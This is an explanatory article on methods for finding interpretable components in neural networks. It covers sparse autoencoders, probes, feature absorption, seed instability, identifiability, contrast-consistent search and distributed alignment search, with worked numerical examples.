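# Supervised and Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Components in Neural Networks

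## What a component is, and how much a researcher can specify in advance

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the many numbers that a neural network uses to compute its outputs. Reading those numbers one at a time explains very little. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, therefore try to split a network into components, which are parts that each do one recognisable thing, such as responding to German text. Some methods leave the search to an algorithm, while others start with a concept or a set of examples chosen by the researcher and look for components that match. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between finding the roles of components and finding components for given roles. Much recent work falls between the two.

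### Activations, directions and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of learned numbers (a weight matrix) and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers that come out are activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Activations change with the input even though the weights are fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it.

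A list of three activations is a point in three-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as 0.6 on the first, 0.8 on the second and 0 on the third. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how much of the pattern the activations contain. Much interpretability work assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, so that this sum tracks how strongly a concept is present and adding the direction to the activations shifts the output towards that concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, a useful approximation and not a universal law. For example, a network can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction captures.

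Single neurons are often poor units of study because they respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers has no sensible one-line description. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

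*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share one neuron. The first pushes the activation to +1 and the second to −1. A readout with a ReLU recovers both correctly unless they occur together, when they cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when neither is present. If each concept occurs independently in one input in a hundred, both occur together in one input in ten thousand. The rarer the concepts, the fewer errors this sharing causes. The nonlinearity matters because a purely linear readout leaves half of each concept's variance unexplained, however rare the concepts are. Three concepts can similarly share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and toy networks have learned this arrangement in training.

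Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise when concepts have perpendicular directions, with no overlap. If two such directions sit at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder and the probe

Older statistical tools such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are neurons, which is too few if superposition is real. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no such ceiling. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a longer list *z*, with one number for each of its units, or latents. Its decoder gives every latent a direction, multiplies each direction by the latent's number and adds up the results:

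*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets all of *U*, *b*, *D* and *c*. The columns of *D* are the latents' directions, and together they make up the dictionary. A latent fires when its entry in *z* is above zero. Over a large body of text, training minimises the average of

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty: the sum of the latent activations, times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

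Suppose a layer has three neurons and an SAE has learned four latents for it.

| Latent | Fires on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | German text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B | questions | (0, 0, 1) |
| C | recipes | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| D | computer code | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) |

A question in German produces the activation (1.2, 1.6, 3). If the encoder measures the activation along each of the four directions, with no offsets, it gets 2, 3, 0 and −2, and the ReLU turns the −2 into zero. The two active latents reconstruct the activation exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 3). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5, all from the penalty. Using the three neurons' values separately would also be exact, but the penalty would be 0.58. Leaving out the German latent would reduce the penalty to 0.3 but raise the error from 0 to 4.

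The first neuron in this example is polysemantic, since its activation goes up for German and for recipes and down for code. Latents A and D point in opposite directions along one line, like the two concepts on one neuron, so a text with equal amounts of German and code would activate neither. The method requires all four directions to have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every latent activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the description any sparser.

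The loss doesn't refer to concepts such as German or recipes. Training produces directions and firing patterns, and a person or a language model then has to look at the inputs on which a latent fires and propose a name for it.

When training a probe, the researcher names the component before finding it. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one as German or not, records the network's activations *h*, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from them. A linear probe learns a direction *w* and an offset *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is high for German inputs and low for the rest. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an influential version, the concept activation vector, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the positive and negative examples. In the three-neuron layer, *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) with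 an offset of −1 would separate German inputs from the rest, and this *w* is the same direction as latent A.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that must make their decisions through concepts labelled by people. They argue that both methods learn a set of directions and combine them with non-negative coefficients. The methods differ in how they select the directions. Components can also come from a network's weights instead of its activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into subcomponents that each read one direction and write another, and that are active when a learned score, the causal importance, is above zero.

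### Degrees of direction

A researcher can train an SAE on a broad sample of text without specifying any concepts in advance, but still has to choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and λ. Training can take a lot of computing power. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and Shi and colleagues report that one public suite of more than 400 SAEs, for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that the training only has to be done once because others can reuse the result, although it may not carry over to a model that has since changed substantially. Naming the latents takes further work. The approach assumes that concepts are directions and that few are active at once, but the researcher does not have to guess correctly what the network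 represents.

Researchers sometimes guess wrong about what a network represents. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of methods for finding meaningful units in networks, describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that the model represented pieces as black or white. Later work found that it represented them as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so each piece's label changes every turn.

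Choosing the training data is the lightest way for a researcher to direct which components a method finds. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. The researcher labels nothing and only needs to know roughly what kind of text contains the concept. This finding also raises a concern, because a method meant to reveal a network's basic units should not depend so much on the text used to train it.

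A researcher can go further by specifying both target data and background data, then looking for components that account for the model's behaviour on the target without interfering on the background. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, did this with the weights of a small language model. Their target was CSS, the code that styles web pages. The method used about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the same model fully. They did not have to specify what the CSS examples had in common, but they had to assume that the examples covered all the behaviour they cared about. They also needed the background data, because components fitted only to the target are arbitrary on other text, so removing one has unpredictable effects there.

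A researcher can specify a single concept in advance by labeling every example for it and training a small classifier, called a probe, on those labels. Training a probe takes very little compute. Most of the work is defining the concept precisely enough to label data for it, which is easy for "written in German" and hard for "deceptive". Probes also won't find a concept that nobody thought to label. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists the need to choose properties in advance as one of the main limitations of probing.

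Finally, the researcher can specify a behaviour and search for the components that produce it, which is called circuit discovery. For example, one might run a model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with its value from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. An exact search repeats this for every candidate component, so the computation required grows with both the number of candidates and the size of the model. Approximations based on gradients are faster but not always accurate. The researcher needs no theory of how the model does the task, but must assume that the task, as a person has defined it, corresponds to something in the network, which is doubtful in some cases. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task while matching it poorly on individual examples.

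These options are not strictly ordered by how much the researcher specifies. Labels describe inputs and a behaviour concerns outputs, so a researcher may specify either without the other. Some methods require more than both. The researcher must supply a full hypothesis about the intermediate steps of the computation, and the method is then used to look for those steps in the activations.

### What "unsupervised" means

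Papers differ on what counts as unsupervised. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) calls discovery unsupervised if no annotations specify what the concepts mean. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* is stricter and counts a search as supervised if the researcher must build task-specific information into the loss function. Vigouroux and Sharkey call their method "fundamentally *unsupervised*" because the user supplies a slice of inputs but no measure of behaviour and no assumption about the task.

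Their method is unsupervised by the first definition. It is harder to classify by the second, because the loss treats target and background examples differently, and belonging to the target set amounts to a one-bit label. Unlike a probe's label, that bit does not name a component. The method may return hundreds of components, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues run into the same difficulty with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction separating true statements from false ones. They describe it as "more unsupervised" than ordinary probing, yet it still requires data sets with clear positive and negative cases. Knowing what the researcher supplied is more useful than knowing whether a method is called unsupervised.

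### Four questions for comparing methods

Coverage is the share of what the network represents or computes that the components account for. Yeh and colleagues describe an early measure called the completeness score, which is the accuracy above chance of predictions made from the concepts alone, divided by the model's own accuracy above chance. Leaving out a single concept can lower this score from 1 to 0. This happens, for example, when the concepts are the model's yes-or-no inputs and its output depends on whether an odd number of them are "yes". A large dictionary covers far more than a single probe, such as one for German, but it may still lack a concept that someone needs.

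Finding components takes people's time as well as computing, and methods that use less of one tend to use more of the other. Researchers using labelled methods do the manual work before training, while those using automatic methods do it afterwards, when they have thousands of unnamed latents to interpret.

A component may not represent what its name suggests. Researchers usually name a latent based on the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can be misleading. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. With a probe, researchers choose the concept in advance, but the classifier may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with it.

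A component can also be accurately named and still play no part in what the network does. Testing whether it plays a part requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes the component and checks whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a component on a six-level scale, from "the activations contain this information" up to an account that predicts how the network will respond to interventions not used in fitting that account. A successful probe supports claims near the bottom of the scale. In one of their examples, removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

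## How an automatic method decides what it finds

Training an SAE minimizes the sum of its reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. A concept gets its own latent only if that lowers this sum more than other uses of the latent would. Training doesn't account for which concepts a researcher wants to study, so the SAE may not have a latent for the one they care about, such as a particular person.

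### The energy of a concept

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, work out the ranking that follows from the reconstruction error. They wanted to make language models forget specific people, and found that removing an ordinary SAE's latents damaged too much other knowledge. Suppose that an activation *h* is a sum of parts *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, one for each concept. The energy *E*ⱼ of concept *j* is the average squared length of its part. If the dictionary rebuilds that part as *m̂*ⱼ, the share of the energy that it captures is

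*C*ⱼ = 1 − (average of ‖*m*ⱼ − *m̂*ⱼ‖²) / *E*ⱼ

The overall error is the sum of the errors on the separate parts. Squaring it gives one term for each concept, plus cross terms for each pair of concepts. If the errors on different concepts are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero, which leaves

reconstruction loss = Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 − *C*ⱼ)

The argument also assumes that the parts have zero mean and are uncorrelated, so their energies sum to the total energy of the activations.

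If two concepts have energies of 100 and 1, capturing 2% more of the larger one lowers the loss by 2, while capturing all of the smaller one lowers it by 1. Energy depends on how often a concept occurs as well as how strongly. A concept present in half of all inputs at strength 2 has an energy of 1 after its average is subtracted (½ × ½ × 2²). One present in a thousandth of inputs at strength 10 has an energy of about 0.1. Such a rare concept may strongly affect the model's output, but the formula does not include that effect.

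To measure the gap in practice, Zehavi and colleagues used a benchmark of invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. They recorded a Qwen model's residual stream near its output and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the background data (the other authors and general text from Wiki pages), the top three directions had a combined variance of 3,787,695. They then removed those directions from the activations for the authors to be forgotten. The top three directions in what remained had a combined variance of 11,517, about 329 times less.

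This procedure strips out the largest background directions before measuring the target, so some gap is inevitable. Zehavi and colleagues report that the gap is far larger than for a random split of the same data. They also note that the ratio describes only what remains after the subtraction, not everything the model represents about the authors.

The paper presents its argument as an account of an incentive, not an impossibility result. Real concepts overlap, and a trained SAE may well find a low-energy concept anyway. In its tests, though, the ordinary SAE did poorly. The five most selective latents for each author were on average only about 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. The paper's remedy is a training term that contrasts the author with the background.

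### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty affects how a dictionary divides the concepts it covers. In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to identify and either division may be useful. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a worse form, in which there are separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

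Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" activates each with strength 1. One latent for each direction would reconstruct the activation exactly and add 2λ to the loss. A single latent pointing halfway between them would also reconstruct it exactly, with an activation of √2, but add only about 1.41λ. The loss on other words need not rise, because the "starts with S" latent can still fire on every other word starting with S. So training tends to produce a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short", and a "short" latent whose direction is partly "starts with S".

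Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one concept occurred only together with another, more general one. The latent for the specific concept took on the directions of both, and the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the two occurred together.

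The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words starting with S fairly well but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

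Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that absorption is often partial, with the general latent firing weakly instead of not at all. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more training data does not reliably reduce it. Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps only because they had a labelled probe for each letter to compare against. Someone who names a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly will see a list of words starting with S and have no reason to suspect that any are missing.

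The penalty can also remove the specific concept instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this case, in which a dictionary keeps a shared direction such as "fruit" and loses what distinguishes apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that *k* kinds of fruit are present, that each adds a distinguishing part of length α at right angles to the rest, and that each active latent costs λ. Dropping those parts adds *k*α² to the error and saves *k* − 1 active latents. This lowers the loss when λ is above

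λ_c = α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

With three kinds of fruit, the threshold is 0.375 when α = 0.5 and 0.015 when α = 0.1. Since α² is the energy of a distinguishing part, raising the penalty removes the weakest distinctions first.

Sparsity can also merge concepts that have no hierarchical relationship. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a dictionary that learns a single "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for red and for triangles, because it can then achieve the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. To address this, *Tree SAE* proposes having the dictionary learn a hierarchy of general and specific latents.

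Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked at whole sets of active latents and found that adding adjectives to a noun switched off some of the noun's latents. If latents stood for separate concepts, the word "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep the latents it activates on its own and perhaps gain some for yellow. The overlap between sets of active latents was also essentially unrelated to human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The SAE is not the only cause of this mismatch, because the model's raw activations largely fail to match those judgements too, and the model may not group things as people do.

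### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers, so changing the random seed changes the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity between paired directions, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

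By this test, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

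Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because their test compares only decoder directions and they used smaller dictionaries. They also compared several kinds of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latent activations instead of using a sparsity penalty, HierarchicalTopK trains for several values of *k* at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

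| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstruct the activations best are the least reproducible. Longer training helps, but the unstable share for TopK levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Training on too little data makes SAEs much less reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction but shared only 2% of its latents with it under a strict test. Training on 50 million tokens raised this to 29%.

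The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and more often responded to surface features such as fragments of words. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This fits the energy argument, because training does little to determine a latent's direction when the latent hardly affects the loss. Researchers studying a rare concept should therefore be cautious, since its latent may be one of those that depend on the seed.

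Unstable latents are more than noise, because they lie mostly within a limited set of dimensions that stays much the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They made 100 concept directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds agreed almost perfectly on the other 80, but found each of the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Different sets of directions can describe points in a plane equally well, so the set found varied from run to run.

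*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature or colour. Language models often represent these concepts as curved shapes, and many different sets of local latents can cover the same shape. On this view, two dictionaries can share no latents and still both capture the shape accurately. The artificial example shows that such ambiguity is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes every unstable latent.

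One remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their latents, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the latents that reappear most often. After brief further training, Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and by design it discards latents that appear in only one run.

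In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead replace the encoder, which ordinarily computes all latent activations in one step, with a search for the best activations for each input. On two vision and two language models, this made the directions 17.6% more similar across seeds than the average of six existing kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% more similar than the best of them. The search makes training slower, and they tested it only on small models.

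Agreement between runs is a useful check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automated tests still gave many of the latents high scores for interpretability, even though the network had learned nothing. A collapse in the share of latents that were stable across runs revealed the problem. But consistent results can still be wrong. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, and absorption follows from the loss, so it should recur with any seed.

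### When unlabelled data are enough

Better training can fix these problems only if the data determine the concepts, a property statisticians call identifiability. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) studied disentanglement, which means learning a representation where each number tracks one independent cause of variation, such as an object's colour or position. They proved that if all one knows about the causes is that they are independent, infinitely many other sets of independent variables can produce exactly the same data, with each variable a mixture of all the true causes. Collecting more data does not help. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

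In the simplest case, two independent concepts each have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of the same width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the cloud doesn't show which pair of axes matches the two concepts.

The solution is to make more assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general method for checking whether a set of assumptions is enough. They define a model as a distribution over concepts and a rule, possibly random, for turning concepts into activations. Different models can fit the same activations. In their example, activations *u* and *v* each occur half the time. One model has a separate concept for each. Another has a concept *a* that occurs three quarters of the time and produces *u* in two cases out of three and *v* otherwise,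 and a concept *b* that always produces *v*. Both models fit perfectly, but given *v*, the concept is certain under the first model, while *a* and *b* are equally likely under the second.

To exclude such cases, Squires and Ravikumar require all the permitted rules to share the same source of noise, which acts only after a step that keeps different concepts distinct. Any two models that fit equally well then differ only by a translation between their concepts. They next list the translations compatible with the permitted rules and those compatible with the permitted distributions. If every translation on both lists is harmless, such as renumbering the concepts, the concepts can be identified from the data. For the round cloud with linear rules, every rotation is on both lists. If the concepts are independent but not normally distributed, only renumbering, rescaling and changes of sign are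 on both lists, which is the classical result behind independent component analysis.

SAEs rely on sparsity instead. If the dictionary is already known, then an activation built from *k* of its directions has only one such description provided that

μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

where μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. Bhalla and colleagues use this condition in their own proof about curved concepts. With three active directions the limit is 0.2. With 60, a typical number for the SAEs above, it is about 0.008, and two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream typically differ from perpendicular by about 0.04. Real dictionaries are therefore well outside the guarantee.

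The guarantee covers the worst case, but recovery often succeeds even when the guarantee does not apply. Choi and colleagues generated data in 768 dimensions with about 60 active directions per example, and their method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly, even when the dictionary had about 12,000 directions. The average similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 directions to 0.18 with about 12,000. The data in these tests determined the concepts, but the SAE's training failed to find them in the larger dictionary. Proofs that training will find an unknown dictionary typically require a starting point close to the right answer, which an SAE with random initial values does not have.

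Even when training works, separate runs can find different dictionaries if several are equally good. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same dictionary if four conditions hold. Adding data cannot make one of these conditions true, namely that all the best solutions contain the same latents.

Real concepts may also have a shape that doesn't fit the SAE's assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, link this problem to Locatello and colleagues' result, since both require the method's assumptions to match the structure of the data. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else. TopK latents can handle some curved boundaries, but the same number fire on every input, which works poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others. In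 tests on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed the concepts that did not fit their assumptions.

Combining latents does not always solve this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a concept's examples surround other inputs, no finite group of ReLU latents can all fire on that concept alone.

### Contrast-consistent search

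Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran into the same difficulty when they tried to find a specific concept without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they wanted to find out what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Because people cannot label answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, the method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that behaves as truth should logically behave.

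They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then adjusted the two groups of activations to have the same average and spread, so that the words "yes" and "no" would not give the answer away. Finally, they trained a probe to output a probability *p* for each statement, using the loss

(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

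The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so outside information is needed to tell which end of the direction means "true".

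Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers. The probe therefore seemed to read a model's knowledge without relying on the model's answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that the loss does not single out knowledge, because a probe that tracks truth is only one of a vast number with a loss of exactly zero. Any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the text mentions a banana, yields another such probe. It outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" in one group, and the reverse in the other.

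This proof does not establish which solution training will find in practice, so they also tested this. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews whose sentiment the probes were supposed to detect. The probes often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling positive reviews from negative ones. In another, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to predict her opinion of the film.

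The method can do well on ordinary questions because the right answer is often the most prominent property that fits the loss. When another property is more prominent, the probe may find that instead. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, particularly in distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so consistency alone cannot separate them.

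## How labels define a component, and how they can mislead

Labels remove some of this ambiguity because the researcher states which concept to find. But the same labelled examples can yield different components depending on how a method turns them into a direction.

### Difference of means and probes

The simplest method averages the activations of the examples that have the concept, averages those of the examples that lack it, and subtracts:

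*d* = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations average (4, 5) on German texts and (1, 1) on other texts. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the German direction, (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the German average is 6.4 and the other average is 1.4. A threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, gives a simple detector. The difference is also useful for steering, since adding (3, 4) to the activations on other texts moves their average to the German one.

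A linear probe can find a different direction from the difference of means, even with the same labels, because it is trained only to separate the two groups. Suppose German adds 2 to the first neuron, while text length adds *n* to both neurons, with the same average in both groups. German texts produce (2 + *n*, *n*) and other texts produce (*n*, *n*). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what German adds, but it makes a poor detector because the first neuron also varies with *n*. A probe can subtract the second neuron from the first by using the direction (1, −1), which gives 2 for every German text and 0 for every other text. Steering along (1, −1) would be a mistake, because it would also lower the second neuron, which German does not affect.

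### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search starts from labelled inputs and a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one and then using the stored value to work out the tens digit. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If some direction holds the carry, then copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

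Let *h*₁ be the activation on the first problem and *h*₂ the activation on the second. Exchanging their values along a direction *v* of length one gives

*h*new = *h*₁ + ((*h*₂ − *h*₁)·*v*)*v*

The network then finishes its computation from *h*new. Training repeats this for many pairs of inputs and adjusts *v* to make the answers predicted by the hypothesis more likely, without changing the network's weights. If the stored value needs more than one dimension, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space and exchanges several of the rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching (replacing activations with those from another input) in transformed coordinates. In the original method, the researcher sets the number of coordinates, while a later version in *Interpretability at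 Scale* (2023) learns it.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the predicted answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect alignments on two tasks. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no grouping of individual neurons fitted the hypothesis that the network first checks each pair, but a rotation revealed the two intermediate results. The second task concerned whether one word's meaning implies another's. The aligned subspace in that task consisted of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words, so a perfect score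 did not mean that the hypothesis described the representation at its finest level.

### A dictionary built from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used averages to build a whole dictionary for one task to measure SAEs against. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had worked out how the language model GPT-2 Small does this. Some of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, detect which name occurs twice and where. Later heads copy the other name to the output.

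They described each sentence by three attributes: the correct answer, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. They then modelled each activation as a sum of one vector for each attribute and the average activation *h̄* over all the sentences:

*h* ≈ *h̄* + *u*(answer) + *u*(repeated name) + *u*(order)

The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the answer, minus *h̄*. It points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. If no linear readout can detect an attribute, its vectors shrink to zero with enough data. This dictionary is less flexible than an SAE because each vector has the same strength whenever it is present.

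Makelov and colleagues first tested approximation. They replaced the activations of whole groups of heads with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They also removed everything the dictionary had captured, leaving only the average and the reconstruction error, to see whether that difference disappeared. The supervised dictionary did well on both checks. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences were significantly worse but still usable, and SAEs trained on general web text were worse still.

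The second test was whether the vectors could control the model's output. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, for example, they subtracted the Mary vector from the activations and added the Mike vector. They then compared the model's next word with the one it produced when they instead inserted activations from a sentence that contained Mike. The two words matched more than 80% of the time when they edited the answer or the order of the names. The test was less informative for the repeated name, because leaving the activations alone often gave the same result.

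No SAE latent is guaranteed to mean "the answer is Mary". Because SAEs may divide up the task differently, Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to choose a few latents to remove and add for each sentence, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target sentence's. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because replacing all of it would succeed trivially. Edits using SAEs trained on the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they required more changes than the supervised dictionary, which needed only one swap. SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task with their directions frozen at random values.

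The third test was interpretability. For each latent, Makelov and colleagues looked for the description that best matched the sentences on which it fired, using the F₁ score, which combines two proportions. If a latent fires on 80 of the 100 sentences whose answer is Mary and on 20 others, 80% of its firings are correct and it fires on 80% of the Mary sentences, so its F₁ score is 0.8. The supervised vectors score 1 by construction, so they were given a harder test, which split the heads' attention scores into interactions between pairs of vectors. Many interactions were close to zero, and the few large ones were the ones expected from the earlier account of the task.

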